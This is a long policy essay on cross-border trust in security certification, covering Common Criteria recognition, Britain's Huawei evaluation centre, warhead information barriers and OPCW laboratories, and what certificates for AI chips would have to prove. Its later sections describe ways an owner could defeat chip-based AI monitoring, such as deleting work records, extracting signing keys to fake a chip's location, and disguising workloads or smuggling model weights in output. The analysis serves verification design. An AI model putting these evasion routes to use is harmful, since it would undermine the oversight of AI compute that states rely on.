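EUCC also lets private companies issue certificates. The Recognition Arrangement accepted in 2000 that non-governmental bodies might do this well. By 2006 its committee had a special procedure for commercial bodies, listed in the Common Criteria Portal's *About The Common Criteria*. The arrangement now excludes purely commercial bodies. SOG-IS excluded them too, on the grounds that recognition requires trust between governmental organisations. Under EUCC, atsec has a certification body that may issue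 certificates at the scheme's higher level, up to roughly EAL5. That body has approved two laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, both in its own group of companies.

One part of a company can therefore review another part's work for a paying vendor. The EU regulation requires testing and certification bodies to operate independently of each other. National authorities monitor both, and other certification bodies assess those that work at the higher level. These safeguards may be enough for a market with common courts and regulators, but a rival state would want a reason to trust a private company that answers to the other side's regulator.

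It is unclear how the new scheme will fit with the Recognition Arrangement in the long run. The regulation provides for new agreements with non-EU countries to replace the existing ones, which member states may continue for a limited period. atsec expects to keep working with Sweden's government scheme under what it calls "CCRA and EUCC Co-existence". Presumably the Swedish agency would have to endorse the company's certificates before non-European members accepted them.

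The evaluation laboratory atsec completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and 52 of the products also appeared on NIAP's list for American government buyers. Without mutual recognition, the vendors of those 52 products would probably have had to pay for a second evaluation in the United States.

### China and Russia

China and Russia have never belonged to the arrangement, although both have adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, China as GB/T 18336 and Russia as GOST R ISO/IEC 15408. Each country's own bodies decide which products pass.

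Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required an approved Chinese body to test or certify certain routers, servers, firewalls and other products before anyone sells them. Foreign vendors have worried most about having to reveal their designs. In 2008 China announced compulsory certification for 13 kinds of security product. The United States, the EU and Japan objected, partly because they expected demands for source code, and China postponed the rule and limited it to government purchases. In late 2014 China issued rules that would have made suppliers to Chinese banks hand over source code, but it suspended the rules in 2015 after more protests.

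In Russia, a defence agency called FSTEC certifies security products, and the FSB, the security service, certifies those that use encryption. The examiners are partly looking for functions that the vendor has not declared, such as back doors, and may want the source code to find them. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies had allowed such reviews, typically in secure rooms where the examiners could not copy the code. Symantec had stopped because it doubted that one of the laboratories was independent enough of the Russian government. Russia has since barred state bodies from using foreign software in important critical infrastructure, starting in 2025.

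A demand for source code is not unreasonable in itself, since a German laboratory also reads source code at EAL4. But a review that reassures the state demanding it can alarm the vendor's own government, which may see a rival looking for flaws to exploit. Reuters found that a Russian laboratory had reviewed software the Pentagon used, and in 2018 Congress passed a law requiring suppliers to disclose such reviews to the US military.

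Chinese companies can still get certificates from member states. In July 2026 the camera maker Hikvision (2026) announced an EUCC certificate for a series of network cameras, which it described as the first in the industry. But a 2018 American law bars federal agencies from buying Hikvision's surveillance cameras, and in 2022 Britain told its departments to stop installing, at sensitive sites, cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law. Neither measure makes an exception for cameras that pass an evaluation. A laboratory that checks a camera for flaws cannot rule out that the Chinese government will later order the maker to add one.

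### How far allies trusted each other

Britain and New Zealand seem to have acted mainly because of cost and weak demand, and the EU wanted a single market, so distrust does not explain every retreat. Even so, states limited recognition more where they had more to lose. Many accept one another's certificates for ordinary office products, but only up to a shallow level of evaluation or against a shared profile, and they keep the right to refuse certificates for products that handle secrets. Only a few European allies agreed to recognize much deeper evaluations, and only for a few kinds of device.

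AI control infrastructure would need examinations at least as deep as those for European smart cards. Some of the states that would have to accept the results do not yet recognise each other's certificates for firewalls.

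## How have rival states tried to trust the same equipment?

A state that does not trust a rival's certificates can ask to examine the equipment. Britain did this with the products its phone and broadband networks used from the Chinese company Huawei. The United States and Russia, and later Britain and Norway, worked on instruments that could check a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples to laboratories in several countries, some of them rivals, and repeatedly tests the laboratories' competence. Only the Huawei case involved commercial computer products, but the weapons inspectors had to plan for governments with much stronger reasons to cheat.

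### Huawei's evaluators in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government. Its staff looked for vulnerabilities in Huawei equipment and reported them to the network operators, the government and Huawei's own developers. Huawei employed the staff and paid for the centre.

This surprised the parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, which had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre but that GCHQ ran it. In its reply, the UK Government (2013) reprinted the committee's objection that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance or to convince anyone that it did. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the evaluators.

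Kim Darroch, the prime minister's national security adviser, reviewed the centre and disagreed. His summary, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), accepts that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest, but he thought it was the best way to keep full access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. Darroch also feared that taxpayers might become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its British customers.

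He recommended more government control instead. GCHQ could already veto appointments through security vetting, and it would now lead the selection of senior staff. An Oversight Board, set up in 2014, would check the centre's competence and independence every year. The head of GCHQ's cyber security arm, now the NCSC, chaired the Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, network operators, Huawei's British company and the centre itself. The Board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision.

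The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes how the centre worked in practice. Evaluators needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and in 2017 three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave. The operators, the NCSC and the centre set priorities together, but the NCSC approved the final list of products to examine. The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence. The auditors found no sign that Huawei had restricted the centre's spending, though it was hard to tell whether the centre had kept to its budget. They didn't assess the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed itself.

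Huawei's evaluators therefore had less reason to be lenient than a commercial laboratory. They had no competitors, and they needed the British government's approval to keep their jobs. But Huawei still had to agree the centre's budget.

### The code they read and the code that ran

Huawei gave the centre its source code, but the equipment in British networks ran binaries, the compiled files, which Huawei produced in China.

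An evaluator could spend months reading a router's source code and find no hidden account for remote access, but the router in the network could still have one if Huawei had compiled its software from slightly different code. The centre therefore wanted to compile the code it had reviewed and check that the result was equivalent to the file Huawei shipped. The Board called this binary equivalence.

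Huawei's headquarters had also been extracting only part of the code from its archives before sending it to Banbury. Huawei sent all the code for these products again by December 2017, and the evaluators noticed that every new package contained more code than before, so they had evidently been working from incomplete material. The Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

Even with all the code, the centre could not reliably reproduce the shipped software. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes this to the way Huawei compiled it. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of the tools could produce different binaries from the same source code on different runs. Many of these build environments were hard to recreate at the centre in Banbury.

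If two binaries differ, the cause may be a leftover file or a hidden function. An evaluator can trace the cause when the process is well controlled, but with Huawei's process that was often impractical, so careless engineering would have concealed tampering almost as well as a deliberate effort to hide it.

Huawei and the centre made one product reproducible, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions the networks did not have. By 2019 the centre and the NCSC had agreed that Huawei should redesign the whole process instead of repairing it product by product.

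Matching the files would only have made the findings of a source-code review apply to the equipment people use. The Board pointed out that a match provides no assurance about the quality of the code, so it would not have shown that the software was secure.

### "Limited assurance"

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board told the national security adviser that any risks from Huawei's involvement "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it could offer "only limited assurance" of this, mainly because of the failure to match the binaries and Huawei's use of outside software that suppliers would stop supporting before the products reached the end of their lives.

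In March 2019 the Board repeated the phrase and criticised Huawei more strongly, reporting "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering and cyber security competence. Over the previous year the centre, with a staff of 38, had completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators.

One study compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases. The newer version had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

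Huawei's coding rules also required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory. The evaluators found places where someone had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. A reviewer searching for the unsafe name would have missed these calls. The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

A certificate rarely gives a relying state this kind of evidence. A laboratory testing one frozen version might have found some of the same bugs, but it would have been less likely to notice that Huawei kept making the same mistakes. The evaluators could follow a product from one release to the next, and the NCSC could ask questions at Huawei's offices. During a visit to Shanghai, the NCSC chose OpenSSL as an example and had Huawei's engineers search their live development database. The search showed that Huawei permitted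 an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known vulnerabilities.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded that the Board's findings confirmed its equipment had no back doors, but the findings did not show this. The NCSC's opinion covered only the defects that the centre had found, and the centre still could not show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Intent is also hard to infer from a bug, because a programmer can make a planted vulnerability look like an ordinary mistake.

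The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) gave the same limited assurance. The centre had found a vulnerability "of national significance" in 2019, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, but it was fixed before anyone exploited it. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020 and supplied eight product builds that met the NCSC's expectations for matching source code to binaries. But the overall quality of Huawei's software had not improved.

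The NCSC saw the discovery of so many problems as evidence that the arrangement worked. There is a good case for this view, since the centre made the risks clear enough for operators to manage and criticised the company that paid its staff. The Board adopted the reports unanimously, so even Huawei's deputy chair agreed to them.

But Britain had less power to get the problems fixed. The NCSC's predecessor first demanded proper control of software versions in 2010. In 2016 the centre wrote a paper that already described many of the later findings, but Huawei rejected it. Huawei eventually promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering, but in early 2019 the Board had still seen no detailed plan. Britain could refuse to buy more equipment, but Huawei's products were already widespread in British networks and would take years to replace.

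### Why Britain decided to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35 percent of the equipment at the edge of the 5G network, where phones connect to masts, but none in the core, which is the most sensitive part. The government was thus willing to accept limited assurance for equipment with a restricted role.

Four months later the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, restricting its access to chips made with American technology, including chips Huawei had designed itself. NCSC analysts expected Huawei either to redesign its products around other companies' chips or to build chips with entirely new tools. They doubted that Huawei could redesign its products securely, given its record in software engineering, and thought that the evaluation centre might never gain confidence in chips built with the new tools.

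The American sanctions also stopped Huawei from sending the centre the affected products or their designs, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on the sanctions list. A third country's sanctions had thus prevented Britain from examining equipment in its own networks. Huawei and the NCSC solved this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that Huawei still owned.

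By then the government had changed its policy. On 14 July 2020 it announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they had (UK Government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). In 2022 it made these requirements legally binding on 35 operators (UK Government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

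The government gave the sanctions as its reason. Washington had also openly pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, so the technical argument may not be the whole explanation. The Oversight Board had no say in the decision, but the centre's work influenced it indirectly, because the NCSC's low opinion of Huawei's engineering came from that work.

The ban also weakened the centre's independence for a time. The Board reported in 2021, without giving details, that a contractual matter connected with uncertainty about the new telecoms law had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. An arrangement that relies on a vendor's cooperation is harder to maintain once the vendor expects to lose its customers.

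### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Britain had Huawei's source code, but an inspector checking a nuclear warhead must work without the design, which the owner keeps secret.

If two states agree to dismantle warheads, each will want to know that the object in the other's container is a real warhead and not an empty casing. Radiation measurements can help because plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and its neutrons help show how much plutonium there is. In 1989 American scientists took a detector aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea, placed it near a cruise missile and identified the uranium and plutonium in its warhead. But a detailed measurement can also reveal the warhead's construction, which its owner wants to keep secret.

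The inspecting side needs assurance that the instrument gives true readings (inspector authentication). The inspected side, called the host, needs assurance that the instrument is safe and leaks no secrets (host certification). Host certification is unrelated to the certification of commercial products.

The two demands conflict because whoever holds the instrument last could have altered it. If the inspector supplies the detector, the host will worry that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter, and will want to take it apart before it is used. But once the host has had it alone in a workshop, the inspector can no longer be sure that it works properly, since it might now show a green light for any object. If the inspector then takes it back to check it, the host will worry about hidden parts again.

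The problem gets worse after the measurement, because the instrument may now hold secret data, so the host won't let the inspector take it home for examination.

### Information barriers and the Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two states wanted to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under IAEA inspection, including pieces that still had a secret shape. The IAEA's inspectors come from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. The two states therefore could not let the inspectors see the raw measurements.

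The proposed answer was an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that lets an instrument measure something secret but show only a simple result. The detectors and computer sit inside a shielded enclosure. The computer compares the measurements with agreed limits and turns on a green or red light. Opening the enclosure during a measurement cuts the power and erases the data.

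The states had to agree on what the green light would mean. The usual tests were whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspector would learn that the object had passed but not by how much. For example, if the threshold was two kilograms, an object with 2.1 kilograms and one with four would produce the same green light.

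Inspectors could gain some confidence by first measuring plutonium that was not secret, with all the data visible, and checking that the lights matched the data. This would show that the instrument could work correctly, but not that it behaved the same way when measuring the secret object, since a hidden switch could change the program in between.

American laboratories demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component. Russian scientists at Sarov later built another with American support and demonstrated it in 2009. The system was therefore technically feasible, at least as a prototype. The United States, Russia and the IAEA had also drafted a model agreement for the inspections, but no state brought an agreement based on it into force, and the IAEA never used an information barrier to inspect either country's weapon plutonium under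 such an agreement.

A green light also doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, because a host could pass all three tests with a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium and keep its warhead. More tests make this substitution harder but reveal more about the warhead's design.

### The British and Norwegian exercises

Britain and Norway began working together on warhead inspection in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so its experts could find out what a non-nuclear state would need to see before it believed a result. The two countries were allies, which made the work easier but less like an inspection between rivals.

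In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in Norway with their roles swapped. Norwegians acted as the nuclear power dismantling a weapon, and the British acted as inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons, so British officials experienced the frustrations of restricted access. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the inspectors could make mistakes without learning anything dangerous. A further exercise followed in Britain in 2010.

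The two countries also designed an information barrier together. In a joint design, both sides choose the components, read the software and agree on the drawings, so neither has to accept a finished device from the other. This removes many suspicions about the design, though either side could still alter an individual instrument later.

Random selection addresses that problem. In a simplified example, the two sides might build ten identical instruments and leave them with the host. On the day of the inspection, the inspectors pick one at random to use on the warhead and five more to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the used instrument because it may contain secrets, while the five that the inspectors take have never been near a warhead.

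If the host has altered one of the ten instruments, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectors use it on the warhead and a 50 percent chance that they take it home and find the alteration. Otherwise it stays unused. If the host alters three, its chance of cheating undetected falls to 5 percent, because the inspectors would have to use an altered instrument and take home five good ones. The chance that they take home at least one altered instrument rises to about 92 percent. The host can protect itself in the same way, by taking a few instruments at random and checking them for hidden transmitters.

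These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise an altered instrument when they take it apart. If the host altered all ten in a way that each examination had only a 10 percent chance of detecting, the chance that five independent examinations would all miss it would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The chance would be higher if all the examiners looked in the same places, as the laboratories that missed EUCLEAK probably did. Random selection is good at catching a few altered instruments but does little against a change to all of them that nobody knows how to find.

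This is why designers of these instruments prefer simple electronics. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and no inspector can check them all. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented an information barrier based on the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. It has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can compare the whole chip with its known design. Chips made in the 1970s are also still available, and nobody then had a reason to hide a function in them that would falsify warhead inspections.

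This simplicity reduces performance. A slow processor can compare a few radiation counts with a limit, but many other measurements need far more computing power.

In 2017, Britain and Norway joined Sweden and the United States for a larger exercise at a British air base, again using a mock weapon. Arms-control treaties have included radiation measurements, but for easier tasks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell one type of Soviet missile from another. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could use them to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, so nobody knows how well these methods would hold up against a host that was trying to cheat.

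### Laboratories that have to keep passing tests

The OPCW has more practical experience. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, and sometimes has to test soil or blood samples for traces of a chemical weapon. A state's rivals would not trust results from its laboratory alone, so the OPCW maintains a network of designated laboratories that have shown they can do this testing.

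Laboratories qualify through proficiency tests, which the OPCW has run about twice a year since 1996. One laboratory prepares samples that may contain chemicals related to weapons. The laboratories being tested aren't told what the samples contain, and have about two weeks to identify the chemicals and support each finding with more than one method of analysis. Another laboratory helps grade the answers. A laboratory gets a lower grade if it misses a chemical and fails if it reports one that was not there.

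To qualify, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and one B in its three most recent tests. It then has to keep taking part, and the OPCW suspends or withdraws its status if its results are too poor. The OPCW publishes these changes, and well-known national laboratories have temporarily lost their status. One laboratory's loss of status does not cast doubt on the whole system, because everyone expects it to happen occasionally. Security laboratories seem to face no such visible penalty.

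In recent years the OPCW has had roughly two dozen designated laboratories for environmental samples and about twenty for blood and urine, with many in both groups. The numbers change after most tests. The network has included laboratories from the United States, Russia, China, India, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. Most are government or military institutes, so the OPCW relies on testing them and comparing their results rather than expecting them to be neutral.

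When a sample is analysed away from the site, the Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse it. The OPCW's laboratory divides the sample and sends them the portions under code, along with control samples that they cannot distinguish from the real one. Some controls are clean and others contain a known chemical. The inspected state may also keep a portion for its own analysis. A laboratory that wanted to falsify a result would have to guess which sample was real, and its result would then differ from those of the other laboratories.

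In 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and the OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed the nerve agent that Britain had identified. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical that incapacitates people. The OPCW replied that it had put a chemical used to make BZ in a control sample to check the laboratory's work.

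The control sample worked as intended, but once the result became known, Russia used it to support an alternative story. The OPCW could refute that story because it had recorded what it put in each sample. Russia still rejected Britain's account of the attack. Laboratories can establish which chemical was present, but usually not who used it, and a government that dislikes the conclusion about who was responsible can keep disputing the chemical findings.

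The system also works only if inspectors get a proper sample. The Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member state, but no state has ever demanded one.

### What each side had to give up

| | Huawei centre | Warhead instruments | Chemical laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Huawei pays for the evaluations and the British government for the audit | The governments taking part | Mostly the laboratories' own governments; OPCW members fund the organisation |
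| Who tests | Huawei employees with British security clearance | Inspectors, using an instrument that both sides have checked | At least two laboratories that have passed recent tests |
| What the inspected side discloses | Source code, equipment and access to engineers | A yes-or-no result about a secret object | A physical sample, of which it may keep a portion |
| How cheating would show | The shipped software does not match the reviewed code | An altered instrument turns up in the random selection | Laboratories disagree or give wrong results for control samples |

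Huawei disclosed far more about its equipment than a nuclear power would about a warhead, but for years Britain had no reliable way to tell whether the disclosure was complete. The warhead instruments reveal very little, and the procedure for choosing them gives inspectors a good chance of catching a host that cheats. But the instruments took years to develop, can be used to answer only a few simple questions, and remain unproven in a real dispute.

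Huawei's evaluators also worked with the products for years and could question their designers, which gave them an advantage over Russian examiners who read Western source code in secure rooms. A relying state would probably learn more from long-term access to products and designers than from a short visit, but that access would also alarm the vendor's government more.

Rival states have used only one of these arrangements, the OPCW's laboratories, to examine real evidence under a treaty. The laboratories' results are easier to check than an evaluation of a router. The OPCW knows what it put into a control sample, so it can grade the answer, and two competent laboratories that receive portions of the same sample should find the same chemical. Nobody knows all the flaws in a router, and planting one would test only whether an evaluator can find that kind of flaw.

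Laboratories cannot divide a piece of equipment between them as they can a chemical sample. Two laboratories can each examine a router from the same batch, but they first need evidence that the two routers match each other and the ones in the network.

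## What would a certificate for AI chips have to prove?

A state that relied on a rival's AI chips would also have to match the examined sample to the installed equipment, but with tens of thousands of devices in one building. A certificate that helped it would have to cover five claims:

- The design does what its maker states.
- The manufactured chips match the design.
- The owner cannot tamper with a chip unnoticed.
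- Nobody keeps a hidden means of access.
- The signing keys are sound and replaceable.

An ordinary Common Criteria evaluation can cover the first claim and most of the last. It covers the other three only in part.

### Signed reports and sealed enclosures

The simplest proposals use attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself. When the chip starts, a small program in its permanent memory checks the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after. This procedure, called secure boot, should ensure that the chip runs only approved system software. The chip also computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A relying state that knows the correct fingerprint can then tell what software is running.

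The fingerprint doesn't show what work the chip has done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step in which the approved software signs a record of each job, stating for example which code and data produced a model. An owner could delete a record to hide a job, so the chip would also keep a secure count of the records. An inspector who received 40 records from a chip whose counter read 43 would know that three were missing.

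*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to a second processor. In its design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can sign reports about it. The processors can also combine their reports, so a state could show that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing without revealing the exact amount. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing keys and may also blow tiny fuses that make the AI chip useless.

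The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking training jobs above a certain size. The owner might set the rules alone, or a group of states might have to agree on them. The design would be public, so any state could examine it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

They also suggest that the processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installs new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. Certification is poorly suited to this schedule because a review can take longer than three months. A certificate could instead cover the enclosure, the permanent part of the firmware and the procedure for approving updates. The relying state would still need to check every update itself.

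### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are less ambitious. In the most promising version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

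According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. Chip makers could probably add it fairly cheaply, using only software. But it works only while the signing key stays in the chip. An owner who extracts the key can put it in an ordinary computer near the server and send the chip anywhere.

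American politicians want location checks because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists regular check-ins with a server as one possible mechanism.

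The bill has since become more flexible. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require some mechanism, and on-site audits could be enough, so a chip could comply without any new security feature. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill describes these audits as "periodic" and doesn't require them to be random, so a smuggler could hide violations before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

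The chip industry may doubt tracking less in private than it does in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, though he had nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

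On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip export bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The three bills presumably include the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not released the final text by 4 December.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American export auditors. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neocloud" providers, which rent out AI computing, to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the total. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

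These measures serve the exporting country, and China would have little reason to trust them. In July Beijing denounced the chip measures planned for the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Even an accurate location report doesn't show what a chip is being used for, which is what an arms-control inspector would most want to know. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

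### Six layers of verification

The study by Baker and colleagues, which appeared in July 2025, does not rely on chips alone. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, it sets out six largely independent ways to check whether a state is following rules on large-scale AI:

| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Severe security problems; existing chips may need replacing |
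| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other signs of undeclared work | Analysis probably needs a separate, trusted group of computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | People may lie successfully |
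| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's help | Third parties can't easily check it |

A fully developed layer could detect violations on its own, so if one failed, a state relying on the layers could still detect violations through the others. The last three layers need little new technology, but the first three need a lot of work, and Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around those three until that work is done.

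Chips offer the most direct view of what a data centre is computing, because at every other layer it has to be inferred from outside. But Baker and colleagues give six reasons to doubt the security features of current AI chips. The first is that researchers with physical access to devices have repeatedly defeated similar protections, sometimes on very small budgets. Some products have improved, however, and publicly known methods for breaking the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones with outdated software.

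The second reason is that chip makers seldom invite leading outside experts to attack their designs. Leading AI chips also lacked a separate region used only for security, which would have been easier to examine. Third, security can slow down a chip or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. Fourth, the relying state may distrust the companies that design and make the chip. Fifth, the chip will be used for its whole working life in a building the other side controls.

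Finally, nobody can repair a fault in the silicon after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### The design does what its maker states

Common Criteria laboratories have the most experience checking this claim. At EAL4 they read source code, and at the highest levels they check mathematical descriptions of the design. A vendor could add machine-checked proofs for a small guarantee processor, which a relying state could recheck.

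How hard a chip is to certify depends on what it is meant to report. Counting operations is fairly simple, but recognising their purpose is much harder because an owner can disguise the code and data. For example, a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, might leave the data centre hidden inside ordinary-looking output. Baker and colleagues list identifying disguised workloads as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a certificate could reasonably cover a chip's count of its operations, but not its report that they were for weather forecasting.

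Parts of the leading AI chips may well have ordinary security certificates, most likely for storing keys or running encryption. As of December 2026, however, no certificate appears to cover whether a chip reports its own work accurately. There also seems to be no collaborative protection profile for such a chip, so members of the Recognition Arrangement would be obliged to recognize an evaluation only up to EAL2.

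### The manufactured chips match the design

Even if a chip's design is perfect, the factory could add a few circuits to it. To find them, a laboratory can remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. It then has to show that the photographs match the claimed layout, and that the layout matches the circuit design that evaluators read.

The second comparison may have the same problem as Huawei's software. Chip designers use programs to turn a circuit description into a layout, and these can produce different results on different runs. Repeating the process also takes a lot of computing power, since modern design work can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues therefore list reliably comparing a scanned layout with its design as a research problem. The comparison would be easier if the laboratory had to check only a small security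 module.

This examination destroys the chip, so an inspector can do it only to a sample. If a share *p* of a very large stock has been altered, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, that number must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, the inspector has to examine 299 chips, and if 0.1 percent are altered, about 2,995. At $30,000 a chip, the first sample would cost about $9 million and the second about $90 million, not counting laboratory work.

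These figures assume that the examination always detects an alteration. If it detects only some, the inspector needs a larger sample:

| Share of chips altered | Examination always detects it | Detects it half the time | Detects it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

In a hall of 10,000 chips, the figures in the first column fall slightly, to 294 and about 2,590, because the inspector never draws the same chip twice. The last figure in the table is larger than the number of chips in the hall.

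The relying state should therefore decide how many altered chips would matter. If useful cheating required altering a tenth of the chips in the hall, examining 29 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. Ten altered chips could not train a frontier model, but they could do harm if the owner had used them to learn how to extract keys. If the factory altered every chip in the same way, inspectors would need to examine only one, provided their method could detect the change. A larger sample would not make up for a method that couldn't. As with the warhead instruments, the inspectors have to choose the sample themselves.

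Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by grinding down many chips at once, each to a different layer. This could save a great deal of time, because a chip can have up to 100 layers. But the method assumes that the chips are identical, which is what the inspector is trying to establish. If only one chip has an extra circuit, the laboratory will miss it unless it happens to have ground that chip to the right layer. The method is better suited to finding a change that the factory made to every chip.

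An alternative is to watch the chips being made. Evaluators of security chips already do some of this when they visit design and production sites to check who has access and how the vendor tracks its parts. Those visits protect an honest vendor from thieves and saboteurs, but a dishonest vendor could still send good chips to the laboratory and altered ones to customers, because the vendor supplies the test samples.

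### The owner cannot tamper unnoticed

Evaluations of smart cards come closest to testing this claim, because the laboratory attacks a device in its possession, using experts equipped with probes and lasers. But a product can still pass if the only attacks that defeat it need more than "high" potential, the top rating on the scale. That limit makes sense for a bank card, since few criminals would spend millions to copy one. A government might well spend that much to defeat ten thousand AI chips, especially if the same method worked on all of them.

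An AI chip is also harder to enclose than a card or a bank's security module. It can use a kilowatt of power or more, so cooling and thick connections have to pass through the enclosure, and each opening gives an attacker a possible way in. A laboratory would have to test the complete assembly, including its cooling, not just the security circuit.

The enclosure must also avoid false alarms. Suppose a state owns 100,000 protected chips, and each year heat or rough handling triggers the alarm on one in a thousand, erasing the keys on 100 chips. The state could open another 20 on purpose and blame the heat. A certificate would therefore have to state a tested rate of false alarms, and the owner would have to hand over every chip that raised an alarm.

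A laboratory test cannot show what happens to a chip over five years in a rival's building. The relying state would need repeated inspections of randomly chosen chips, perhaps with sealed cameras recording between visits.
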